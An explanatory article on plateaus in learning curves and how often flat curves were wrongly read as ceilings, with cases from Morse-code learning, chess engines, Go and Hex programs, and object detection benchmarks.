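# Plateaus in learning curves: when a flat curve was taken for a ceiling, and how often that was wrong

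## Learning curves, plateaus and claims of a ceiling

A learning curve plots how well a person or machine performs a task against whatever went into learning it, such as hours of practice, number of examples or computing power. Most learning curves rise steeply at first and then more slowly. A stretch with little or no improvement is a plateau, and people who see one often conclude that the learner, or the method of learning, has reached its limit. Psychologists were debating that conclusion decades before anyone trained a computer program, in an argument that began over telegraph operators.

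William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter published two studies of people learning Morse code, in 1897 and 1899. *Three Legacies of Bryan and Harter* (Lee and Swinnen, 1993) reports that every learner they examined went through periods with no improvement in receiving code. Bryan and Harter explained these plateaus by a hierarchy of habits. A beginner listens for single letters, which limits how fast anyone can take down code. Once the letters need no attention, the learner starts to hear whole words, and later phrases, and speed rises again. On this account, the lower habit is becoming automatic during the plateau even though speed isn't improving, so the speed at the plateau is a poor guide to the learner's eventual speed.

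Later researchers questioned whether the plateau existed at all. Lee and Swinnen call the nature of change in learning to receive code probably the most contentious issue to come out of this work. In 1958 the psychologist Fred Keller reviewed later data in "The Phantom Plateau" and did not find a plateau. Paul Fitts and Michael Posner reported in 1967 that almost all motor skills improve gradually with practice, and denied that plateaus occur. Watson, writing in 2002 on the mailing list *AUDITORY Digest*, judged Bryan and Harter's plateaus to be statistically "more in the eye of the beholder", but called their data remarkable in other ways. Even so, a 1993 paper on deliberate practice by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, quoted by Matuschak in *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop*, credits the two studies with identifying long periods in which learners seemed unable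 to improve.

Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that ten learners each receive 10 words a minute and then jump to 20, the first in week one, the second in week two, and so on. Each learner's curve is flat before and after the jump, but the average climbs by one word a minute each week and has no plateau. Anglim's (2011) doctoral thesis on skill acquisition traces this problem through the literature. Newell and Rosenbloom concluded in 1981, often from group data, that a power function fits practice so well that it should be called a law. In 2000, Heathcote and colleagues modelled individuals and found that an exponential function tended to fit better. Haider and Frensch argued in 2002 that group averages smooth over the jumps individuals make when they switch to a better strategy, though they had data from only one study. These studies don't establish whether averaging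 accounts for the data that Keller reviewed.

Lu, Marghetis and Yang (2022), in *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning*, accept that individual learners plateau. They describe many plateaus as periods in which a learner has mastered a strategy that works but is not the best available. Switching to a better one lowers performance at first, then raises it above the plateau. In their model, skill grows only while the task is somewhat harder than the learner's current skill. If the difficulty stays constant, skill rises to meet it and stops. If the difficulty goes up by a fixed step each time the learner catches up, the same simulated learner dips, recovers and passes each earlier plateau. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real people, but it shows that an observer who saw only the constant-difficulty run would mistake a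 limit set by the task for the learner's own.

### What the horizontal axis measures

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) defines a learning curve as performance on a task as a function of some resource. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and distinguishes two types of curve.

An observation learning curve plots error against the number of training examples, *s*. Its formal value, C(*a*, *s*), is the error of learner *a* averaged over all possible datasets of size *s* and over the randomness in training. An iteration learning curve holds the dataset fixed and plots error against training time or steps, *t*, which gives C(*a*, *s*, *t*). Because the learner keeps seeing the same examples, a plateau in an iteration curve may mean only that it has learned what it can from them. For learners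 that train until progress stops, Mohr and van Rijn note, C(*a*, *s*) is the limit of C(*a*, *s*, *t*) as *t* grows. Each point on the observation curve is then the level at which an iteration curve flattens, so training can plateau at every dataset size while error still falls as examples are added.

Debates about large AI systems use three further axes: model size, compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and calendar date. Compute combines several resources, since more of it can mean more data, more training steps or a larger model. Date is even harder to interpret, because a plot of the best score each year connects systems with different recipes. A recipe consists of the architecture (the model's internal structure), the data, the training procedure and the settings of the optimizer, which adjusts the model's internal weights. If such a plot goes flat, the methods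 may have reached their limit, or nobody may have trained a bigger system that year. Anglim similarly complains that learning curves in industrial engineering typically confound what employees learn with improvements in technology.

### How steady improvement comes to look flat

The middle column below shows a hypothetical classifier whose error rate halves every time the number of training examples, *N*, grows tenfold. Its error in percent follows the power law 40 × (*N*/1,000)^(−0.301). The right-hand column shows a second classifier that has the same first two scores but can never get below 4% error.

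| Training examples | Error, steady power law | Error, power law with a floor of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 7.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.5% | 5.4% |

On a linear axis from zero to ten million examples, the first classifier's error falls from 40% to 5% in the first tenth of the width and by another 2.5 points over the rest. The second million examples remove about 0.9 points of error and the tenth million about 0.08, so the curve looks as if it has stopped falling.

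A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is the same as the distance from one million to ten million. With logarithmic scales on both axes, each tenfold increase in data moves the curve the same distance to the right and each halving of the error moves it the same distance down, so the middle column becomes a straight line with a slope of −0.301. The classifier improves by the same proportion with each tenfold increase at the end as at the beginning. Each halving needs ten times as many examples as the one before, which may be an excellent reason to stop, but a larger budget would still improve the classifier.

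The second classifier follows 4 + 36 × (*N*/1,000)^(−0.352). Psychologists use the same form for practice curves; Anglim writes it as θ₁*x*^(−θ₂) + θ₃, where θ₃ is the asymptote, the level that performance approaches with unlimited practice. On logarithmic axes this curve bends towards the horizontal, so the plot can in principle distinguish a real floor from an error rate that keeps falling but needs ever more examples. However, the bend appears late. At 100,000 examples the two classifiers differ by 1.1 points, and on a test of 1,000 questions an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 0.95 points. Someone with only the first three rows could not tell which classifier was which, although by the last row one has more than twice the error of the other. S-curves, which rise slowly, then fast, then level off, have the same problem when fitted to a record that has not yet levelled off.

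Mohr and van Rijn give a precise definition of saturation, the usual word for a finished curve. They assume that a curve converges to some value, the learner's limit performance. The saturation point is the point after which the curve stays within a small chosen distance, ε, of that limit, and they call everything to the right of it the plateau. The saturation point can depend heavily on ε. For the steady classifier in the table, whose error approaches zero, it is about 210 million examples with ε at one percentage point and about 440 billion with ε at a tenth of a point.

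A second difficulty, which no choice of ε removes, is that the definition refers to all later values of the curve, and nobody partway along has seen those. Mohr and van Rijn add that a curve can have intermediate plateaus, stretches of almost constant performance with improvement still to come. While it lasts, an intermediate plateau looks just like a final one. Extrapolation can still work, since the large empirical studies in their survey found that most observation curves bend only one way, with gains that shrink steadily. The exceptions are mainly in deep learning, which is also where most of the recent ceiling claims are. There, error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, and some training runs stall for a long time before they improve.

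### Three statements that people run together

The claim that a curve is flat describes existing measurements. It can be wrong if the noise in the test is larger than the improvement, or if a linear axis makes a steady gain look flat, but better measurements of the same system will show whether it is true.

"This recipe will not improve" is a prediction. It asserts a conditional ceiling, which is a limit on what one stated recipe can reach, however long anyone runs it or however far they scale it up. Because the prediction goes beyond the measured part of the curve, supporting it takes either more of the curve or some understanding of why the recipe stops there. The claim must also specify the recipe, because a claim that "neural networks" or "scaling" has hit a limit covers a whole family of recipes, most of which no one has tried.

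"Nothing will do better" means there is an absolute ceiling, a limit that no recipe can pass. Some tasks have one. For example, no method of guessing the toss of a fair coin is right more than half the time in the long run. This follows from what a fair coin is, and the failure of many guessing methods would not prove it. Nobody can test every recipe, so support for an absolute ceiling generally has to come from the task itself.

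It is easy to slide from the second statement to the third, and the technical vocabulary has sometimes encouraged this. Mohr and van Rijn mention an earlier paper that, after experiments with only two types of model, used the "limiting performance" of a dataset to mean the best that any learner could achieve on it. They define limit performance for one particular learner, so it is a ceiling conditional on that learner.

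Keller and Watson disputed whether the telegraph operators' curves were really flat. Letter-by-letter listening plausibly has a top speed, and Bryan and Harter's explanation depends on it. But the plateau cannot have been an absolute ceiling, because on Bryan and Harter's account the same learners went on to receive faster. The cases that follow, from chess programs to language models, also need a separate verdict on each claim, because a person can be right that a curve is flat and that the method behind it has reached its limit, but badly wrong about the limit of the task.

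### Four causes of a plateau

A plateau shows that measured performance has stopped improving, but not why. In machine learning, the cause may be the architecture, the data, the optimization or the evaluation.

When a plateau has an architectural cause, the model cannot represent anything better than what it has already learned. For example, a classifier that can only separate two classes with one straight line will get at most three of the four cases of "one or the other, but not both" right, however many examples it is trained on.

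When the data cause a plateau, the examples are too few or of the wrong kind. A spelling checker trained only on newspapers will at some point stop improving on medical prescriptions, and another million newspapers will hardly help.

A plateau has an optimization cause when the training procedure is stuck or badly set. Suppose the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is *w*², and gradient descent adjusts *w* with a learning rate (which sets the size of its steps) of 1. If *w* starts at 3, it jumps to −3, then back to 3, and the loss stays at 9 forever. With a learning rate of 0.25, *w* halves at every step and the loss approaches zero.

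A learning curve can flatten because the test cannot measure further progress. On a spelling test of twenty easy words, a competent adult and a lexicographer would both get full marks.

The recipe includes the architecture, data and optimizer settings. A plateau caused by any of these can be a real ceiling for that recipe, even if it disappears when someone changes the right part. The test is not part of the recipe. If a flaw in the test causes the plateau, the system may still be improving, and even the weaker claim that this recipe has stopped getting better can be false.

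*Plateaus and Asymptotes*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes a period when researchers worried about experts whose performance had settled well below their best. Applied researchers blamed the systems these experts worked with, while basic researchers blamed their training and took up deliberate practice, which means effortful work on one's weak points. The article separates plateaus from asymptotes because the means of overcoming them differ, and it aims to distinguish real limits from "spurious" ones. A performance curve alone could not have shown whether the systems or the training were to blame. Researchers would have had to change one, keep the other the same, and see whether performance changed.

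## Chess, Go and Hex programs

Playing two programs against each other shows which is stronger, so board games allow a stricter test of a claimed ceiling than most fields do. The first long dispute over such a ceiling concerned chess, with playing strength plotted against search depth. A chess program of the 1970s or 1980s looked ahead through sequences of moves, scored the position at the end of each with a hand-written formula (the evaluation function), and played the move that guaranteed it the best score. Search depth is the length of these sequences, measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. Each extra ply multiplies the computation several times over.

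The vertical axis was the Elo rating, in which only differences are meaningful. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

### Searching one ply deeper

In 1982 Ken Thompson had copies of his machine Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play matches in which one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply was worth 246 Elo points on average over depths of three to eight plies, and that the gain did not shrink with depth. Thompson and Joe Condon ran a second experiment in 1983, over four to nine plies, which gave 217 points per extra ply.

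The first figure fits a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Monroe Newborn, who had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 points. If an extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, it needs 2.46 doublings and should add 246 points. Condon and Thompson found that the rule held between four and six plies, but at greater depths ratings rose more slowly than it predicted. They left any major conclusion to the reader.

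Heinz writes that almost everybody shared the intuition that extra search must eventually bring smaller gains. The programmers of Chinook, a checkers program that lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley in the early 1990s, went further and argued that checkers was close to the point where deeper search stops being worth the extra computation, and that someone would have to solve this problem before computers could dominate chess. IBM's Deep Blue, a machine built for very fast search, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

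Meanwhile, the self-play curves showed no flattening. Hitech gained 195 points per ply in 1990 and Phoenix gained 228 in 1996. In 1997 The Turk scored better with each extra ply from depth six onwards. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, noted that extra plies brought shrinking gains in Othello and checkers, and believed that the same must be true of chess. On their account, which Heinz summarises, self-play hid the effect because the programs made so many mistakes that each extra ply still removed many of them, and because games between copies of one program ran abnormally long, which would give the deeper searcher more chances to profit. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, called the earlier straight-line results misleading and attributed them to peculiarities of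 chess and of chess programs.

Heinz was not convinced by this evidence. He objected that nobody had played enough games. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. If a program scores 75% over 20 games, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or just under 10 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from 56% to 94%, or from about 40 to about 480 Elo points. Matches that short could not reliably detect a decline from 250 points per ply to 150, or a rise. The Turk's 80-game matches were not much better.

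Heinz estimated that a match needed at least 1,000 games. He had copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, play 14,650 games in seven matches. The table shows his results beside those in Stockfish's *Useful data*. Stockfish is a free program that now leads the field.

| Depth of the two copies (plies) | Fritz 6: gain in Elo | Fritz 6: draws | Stockfish: gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 159 | 30.5% | 153 |
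| 7 v 6 | 169 | 35.5% | 131 |
| 8 v 7 | 137 | 40.4% | 191 |
| 9 v 8 | 118 | 45.3% | 186 |
| 10 v 9 | 112 | 48.5% | 162 |
| 11 v 10 | 101 | 51.3% | 126 |
| 12 v 11 | 84 | 52.4% | 89 |
| 15 v 14 | not played | not played | 67 |
| 18 v 17 | not played | not played | 52 |

Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gains from deeper search were smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8, but could not determine by how much. *Self Play Statistical Significance* (2002) recalculated his confidence levels and found them higher than he had reported. The deeper-searching copy of the program lost about 11% of its games at nearly every depth, but it won fewer and drew more as depth increased.

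Stockfish's column may also explain why Thompson saw no decline. Its gain per ply rises from 92 points at depth 3 to 191 at depth 8, and the long decline starts only after that. The two columns don't match row for row, because each program cuts some lines short and extends others in its own way. Still, someone who stopped testing Stockfish at eight plies would have had no reason to predict the decline.

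None of this shows a program that has stopped improving, since an extra ply is still worth 52 points at the bottom of the table. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn ran Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions and counted how often one more ply changed its choice of move. The rate stayed at 15% to 17% between 9 and 14 plies, which also suggests that improvement had not stopped. Guid and Bratko (2007) studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three programs. They found that the rate at which returns diminish depends partly on the quality of the evaluation function, so a better evaluation function gives a different curve for depth.

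### The rating of perfect play

Chess has an absolute ceiling, since no program can do better than perfect play, and several people have tried to estimate its rating. The best-known estimate is 3571, from Regan, Macieja and Haworth's *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. The paper uses a method from Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), which rates players by the quality of their moves rather than the results of their games.

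The derivation goes in four steps. The researchers collected games between players of nearly equal rating, at 2700, 2600 and so on down. They had the program Rybka 3 analyse each position to a depth of 13 plies and score the alternatives. They then fitted two numbers for each rating level, which describe how readily a player at that level distinguishes good moves from slightly worse ones and how reliably the player avoids bad ones. From those numbers they calculated the average error per move that each level would make on one common set of positions. It came to 0.0572 at 2700 and 0.0883 at 2200, in units of about a pawn. A straight line through the six levels from 2200 to 2700 is

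rating = 3571 − 15,413 × (average error per move).

Set the error to zero, and the rating is 3571.

The line was fitted over a range of 500 rating points, and the rating it gives for zero error is 871 points above that range. "Zero error" also means only that a player agrees with Rybka 3 at 13 plies, so a player strong enough to find moves that Rybka undervalued would appear to be making mistakes. Regan and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the figure holds from the vantage of Rybka 3 at that depth. They add a check that doesn't depend on the line. If a 2800-rated player can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, that player scores 1%, so no opponent can be more than about 800 points ahead.

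Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, made a similar argument for a ceiling of 3500 to 3600. He supposed that a slightly randomised version of a 2017 champion program could score 10% to 15% against any strategy. In seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he widened the range to 3500 to 4000 and showed how little his data could settle. Straight-line fits to newer data put perfect play at 3193 for classical tournaments and above 4600 for fast games on Chess.com, which has its own rating scale. The program he used to analyse the games itself plays at 3100 to 3200 under the limits he set. Regan concluded that the measurements hit "a horizon of noise" above about 3100.

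Engines now have ratings above Regan's estimate of 3571, but this does not refute it, because the two are on different scales. A list that a forum user posted in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025) has Stockfish 17.1 at 3816. Regan's estimate is based on the ratings of human tournament players, while engine lists are based on games between engines. Adding 500 points to every entry in an engine list would not change the results it predicts. *Truth From Zero?* records that in 2017 one list had Stockfish at 3226 while another had a version of it above 3400.

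It would be fairer to test the premise, which Regan said would be refuted by a program that scored more than 90% against a randomised Stockfish 8. The data in Stockfish's collection come close to refuting it. Across three sets of openings, Stockfish 15 finished between 468 and 564 Elo points above Stockfish 8, which implies a score of 94% to 96%. But each side had about five seconds in those games, and Regan had in mind a better-equipped Stockfish 8, which would make fewer mistakes.

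The journalist Frederic Friedel has since argued, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), that no engine will ever pass 4000, because chess is a draw and a strong enough player will always steer the game to one. This is a good argument that some limit exists, provided that chess really is a draw with best play, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It gives no reason for 4000 in particular. Peter Gerdes pointed out in a comment on Regan's post that, to earn the highest rating, a player should set problems that imperfect opponents will get wrong, which a player who merely never errs need not do. "Perfect play" may therefore not have a single rating.

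### Draws, and a new evaluation function

The rise in draws seen in Heinz's matches has become a measurement problem. If two engines draw every game, their ratings are equal, even if one of them is much stronger. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines as a hobby, reports that Stockfish 16 played 1,000 games against another engine, Torch 1, from balanced starting positions. It won 64, lost 20 and drew 916, for a lead of 15 Elo points. Had it won all 84 decisive games, its lead would still have been only 29 points.

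Pohl's remedy is to start from openings that give White a clear advantage. The engines play each opening twice, once with each colour, so neither gains from the imbalance. A stronger engine will more often win with White and hold the draw with Black. From one such set, Stockfish won 347 games, lost 116 and drew 537 against the same opponent, and its lead became 82 points. In both tests it won about three games for each one it lost. If the advantage is too large, White wins both games of a pair and the engines are level again. Pohl recommends a draw rate between 45% and 60%.

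In August 2021 the Stockfish project adopted Pohl's unbalanced openings for its own tests. Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected the change to cut draws there from about 90% to about 50%. The choice of openings affects how much progress the tests show. With a minute per side and a small bonus per move, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings and by 72 from balanced ones. A curve plotted from balanced openings would therefore seem to approach a ceiling much sooner. Neither figure is the true one, but Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much thinking time to play level with Stockfish 17, so the program is unlikely to have nearly stopped improving.

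Stockfish's improvement also slowed, until its developers changed how it evaluates positions. In very fast games from one set of openings, versions 8 to 11 gained 96, 47, 57 and 32 Elo points over their predecessors. One participant in the forum thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020) described an "elo drought" after version 11. All these versions scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand and tuned over many years. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network of a type invented by shogi programmers, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). It learns to evaluate by training on millions of positions that the engine has already scored with a moderately deep search. It is fast because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again.

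Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points, give or take two, over the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 games. With eight processor threads and a longer time limit, the gain was 89 points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* estimates that version 12 was about 130 points stronger than version 11. In the same series of fast games as above, the step from 11 to 12 was 174 points, and each of the next three versions added more than 70. The search was much the same as before, and its strength had been limited by how well the program evaluated positions.

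A smaller stall followed in 2025. *Stockfish 5 months progress?* reports a 400-game match that Uski ran between version 17.1 and the development version five months later. The score was 200.5 to 199.5, and Uski concluded that there had been no progress. Another user correctly objected that 400 games cannot detect a small gain, since the 95% interval is roughly 24 Elo points either way. But Uski also pointed to two larger tests, of 20,000 and 60,000 games, that supported the conclusion, so the curve probably was flat. Version 18 then gave the network new inputs that mark threatened pieces, and Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. Part of that gain may predate the stall, because version 17.1 came between the two. For version 19, in 2026, they report up to 44 points more.

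### Go before and after neural networks

Draws are rare in Go, and programs had more room to improve there than in chess. For decades Go programs were weak while chess programs caught up with masters. A Go position has far more legal moves than a chess position, and nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go. Lack of commercial incentive was not the obstacle, according to ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol*, since tens of millions of Go players in East Asia might have bought a strong program.

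The programmer Rémi Coulom worked around the missing function in 2006 with a method now known as Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many games from the current position to the end, choosing moves more or less at random, and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It then spends more of its playouts on the moves that are doing well. Programs became much stronger, but their progress later slowed again. By the early 2010s the best had reached about amateur 5-dan, a strong club player's level, and still needed handicap stones (free extra moves at the start) against professionals. In 2012 the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the highest rank, with five stones and then with four. In 2013 Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, beat Yoshio Ishida, also of the highest rank, with four.

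This learning curve is coarse because it rests on a handful of exhibition games with handicaps in whole stones, and "plateau" may be too strong a word for it. People in the field still drew a forecast from it. In 2014 Coulom thought that a machine might need another ten years or so to beat a top professional without a handicap. Many people expected it to take at least that long, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

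DeepMind kept the tree search in AlphaGo but guided it with two neural networks, one trained to propose moves and the other to estimate who was winning. Coulom's forecast failed because the method changed, and he may have judged the existing method correctly. Nobody has shown that random playouts and hand-made patterns alone would have beaten a professional by 2016, or by 2024.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned from self-play without any human games, twice, which allows a closer look at a plateau within one family of training recipes. The first run lasted three days and used a network of 20 residual blocks (a block is a small group of layers). After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It improved more slowly from then on, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0. For the second run DeepMind doubled the network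 to 40 blocks and trained it for 40 days, on 29 million games instead of 4.9 million. This program reached a rating of 5185, which *Truth From Zero?* puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. It also won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program than the one that had played Lee.

The first run ended far below the limit of the method, though someone who saw only its last day could reasonably have concluded that it had stopped improving. It may have been close to the limit for a 20-block network on that schedule. The two runs differ in both network size and number of games, so comparing them does not show how much each contributed.

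Developers who copied the method came to expect such stalls. Leela Zero, a public project that used volunteers' computers to repeat DeepMind's work, started with a small network and moved to larger ones as progress slowed. David Wu made this switch a routine part of training his program KataGo. A larger network trained alongside the current one on the same games and replaced it once its loss had caught up. Small networks learn quickly at first but larger ones go further, so a plateau in this setting is a strong reason to enlarge the network. Lowering the learning rate can also restart a stalled run, in Go as in other fields.

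Computing perfect play on the full 19×19 board is still infeasible, so we don't know how far AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating of 5185 is below the maximum.

### Hex, where the ceiling is known

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the performance ceiling on those boards is known. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used MoHex to set the top of the rating scale. Perfect play is rated zero, and anything weaker has a negative rating.

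Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 copies of the agents at intervals during training and had each copy play 1,024 games against every other copy on its board size. The strongest agents then played the Hex program MoHex, and the best of them scored 50%. That is the most anyone can score against a perfect opponent when the two take turns to start, because the player who moves first in Hex can always force a win.

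Jones plotted rating against training compute, and each run followed a rough S-curve from random play to its own plateau. He used the term "compute frontier" for the best rating that any agent achieved at each amount of compute. The frontier starts flat, because a little training does not lift an agent above random play. It then climbs by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute and goes flat again at zero. No run of any size rises above zero, but a run that flattens below it has reached the limit of its own network or training, and some other run passes it.

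Each step up in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The largest board was six steps above the smallest, so it needed about 118,000 times as much compute. The pattern was so regular that Jones could fit a formula to the small boards and predict the frontier on larger ones that he had left out of the fit, and the prediction error shrank quickly as he added boards. He had wondered whether the curves would jump, as if an agent had suddenly grasped a key idea, but they never did. He cautions that this may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

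If the compute needed for perfect play kept rising sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, an 11×11 board would take 49 times as much as a 9×9 board. Nobody could check that the play was perfect, though, because there would be no perfect opponent to test it against.

In the rising part of the frontier, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. This would mean that more compute mostly gives an agent more chances to find a good strategy, but he presents the match only as a coincidence worth testing. He also varied how much a trained agent searched during play, and found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search at the same strength. A trained agent can therefore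 get stronger by searching more, which a training curve drawn at one fixed amount of search doesn't show.

According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero's rating in Connect Four and Pentago also rises with the logarithm of compute and scales with network size.

### Verdicts

Chess programs gain less from each extra level of search depth as they search deeper. Some people expected this, but for almost twenty years they had no data that could show it. Others wrongly took the diminishing returns as a sign that chess programs were approaching a limit, but better evaluation functions kept adding strength at the same depth. An absolute ceiling exists, but the estimate of 3571 Elo is extrapolated from human games and is little help in judging how far Stockfish is from it. In tests that use balanced openings, much of the flattening at the top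 of the curve comes from draws.

The Go forecasters judged the programs of 2014 correctly. Their curve had few data points but probably did flatten, and the method behind it may well have had a ceiling below professional strength. Their forecast of when programs would reach that strength was about eight years too late because they assumed every method had the same limit.

Only the Hex plateau is certain to be a ceiling. The curves alone could not have shown this, because a frontier that went flat 100 points below perfect play would have had the same shape. Jones could call the plateau final because he had an independent benchmark in MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so his conclusion is established only for those sizes.

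## Object detection and the question of more data

Object detection means drawing a box around every object of certain kinds in a photograph and naming each one. From 2006 to 2012 researchers compared their detectors each year on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, such as buses, cats and sofas. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%. The detector ranks its boxes by confidence. Its average precision (AP) is high if the correct boxes come first and few objects are missed, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

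Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wrote that scores on the VOC benchmark had plateaued, and that the small gains of 2010 to 2012 came from combining existing systems. They were introducing a rival method, and their own comparison shows some progress. On the VOC 2010 test, the most popular type of detector scored 33.4% and the best detector at the time scored 40.4%.

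Over a longer period, both the scores and the number of training images had clearly risen. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) tested whether more data alone would keep detectors improving.

### Ten times as many images

The leading detectors of the time worked on HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients). These divide an image into small cells and record how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. A template is a grid of weights over the cells, with large weights where the object usually has edges. The program slides it across the image at many sizes, and wherever the weighted sum of the features is high, it reports an object. A bus looks different from the front and from the side, so researchers used a mixture of several templates per class and kept the best score:

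score = max over *m* of (*w*ₘ · φ + *b*ₘ)

Here φ is the list of HOG features in the window, *w*ₘ holds the weights of template *m*, and *b*ₘ is a constant that makes scores from different templates comparable.

Zhu and colleagues built a training set for 11 of the 20 classes with 81,075 labelled objects, compared with 6,167 in the original. They picked photographs from Flickr the way the organisers had and paid online workers to draw the boxes. They trained mixtures of 1 to 16 templates, using from 50 examples of a class to all of them. They also trained face detectors on up to 900 faces seen from 13 angles, where the causes of a failure were easier to see.

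At first, extra data sometimes made the detectors worse. Standard software fixed the setting that controls how hard the program tries to fit every example, and with more examples the same value led to overfitting. When Zhu and colleagues chose the setting afresh for each amount of data, the decline disappeared. Untidy data also made detectors worse. A template trained only on frontal faces made 470 errors on the full training set, while one trained on all the faces made 900, even though the second had a lower value of the loss that training minimises.

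With these faults corrected, the mixtures still saturated at about 10 templates and about 100 examples per template. All 11 curves appear to have levelled off on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis they keep rising slowly, in roughly a straight line. Zhu and colleagues extrapolated the steepest curve, for motorbikes, and found that it would reach 95% after about 10¹² examples, though they noted that 95% might not be achievable with these features.

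### Which part had reached its limit

HOG features discard information, which limits how well any detector that uses them can score. Nobody can calculate that limit, but if another detector scores higher than the templates on the same features, the templates cannot have reached it. Zhu and colleagues used this reasoning to distinguish a limit of the features from a limit of the model.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used part models, which have small templates for parts of an object, such as a wheel or an eye. In a deformable part model, the parts can shift relative to one another, but shifting them lowers the score. Each arrangement of the parts amounts to one whole-object template, so the model is equivalent to a mixture of roughly 10²⁰ templates that share their parts. They also built an intermediate version, which shares parts but allows only arrangements that occur in the training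 images.

| Detector (all on HOG features) | Faces, AP | Buses, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of whole-object templates | 76% | 56% |
| Shared parts, arrangements seen in training | 78.5% | 64% |
| Shared parts, any arrangement | 79% | 63% |
| Shared parts with hand-marked positions, arrangements seen in training | 85% | not tested |
| Shared parts with hand-marked positions, any arrangement | 91% | not tested |

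The last two rows are not a clean comparison, because the eyes, noses and other landmarks in the training faces had been labeled by hand, and the mixtures were trained without those labels. The bus column is cleaner because the detectors had the same photographs and the same features. Sharing parts added seven or eight points there, so the mixtures had hit a limit of their architecture, well below the limit of the features. Sharing helps because most whole-object shapes are rare, so a template for one has few examples to train on, while a part can be trained on every example that contains it.

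More data still helped, since the mixtures were improving slowly. But the best face detector reached 91% with fewer than 200 faces, and by extrapolation the mixture would have needed 10¹⁰ to do the same.

*Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) describes a similar test, in which a deformable part model also saturated, gaining only modestly as its training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images. A detector built from individual training examples kept improving throughout but remained worse than the part model.

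In *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, a summary from 2012, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues saw "currently little benefit to simply increasing training dataset sizes". They are more careful in the full paper, where they call for better models that can make use of big data and note that other approaches, including deep learning, might depend on data differently.

### R-CNN

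Deep learning moved object detection past its plateau. Girshick and colleagues introduced R-CNN, which starts with about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object. It passes each region through a convolutional neural network, which applies small learned filters across its input and here produces 4,096 numbers. One linear classifier per class then scores those numbers, much as a template scores HOG features.

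R-CNN scored 53.7% on VOC 2010 and 53.3% on VOC 2012, where it beat the previous best by more than 30% in relative terms. An older system that used the same candidate regions with hand-designed features had scored 35.1% on VOC 2010. R-CNN scored 50.2% there even without its final box-adjustment step, so most of the improvement must come from the learned features.

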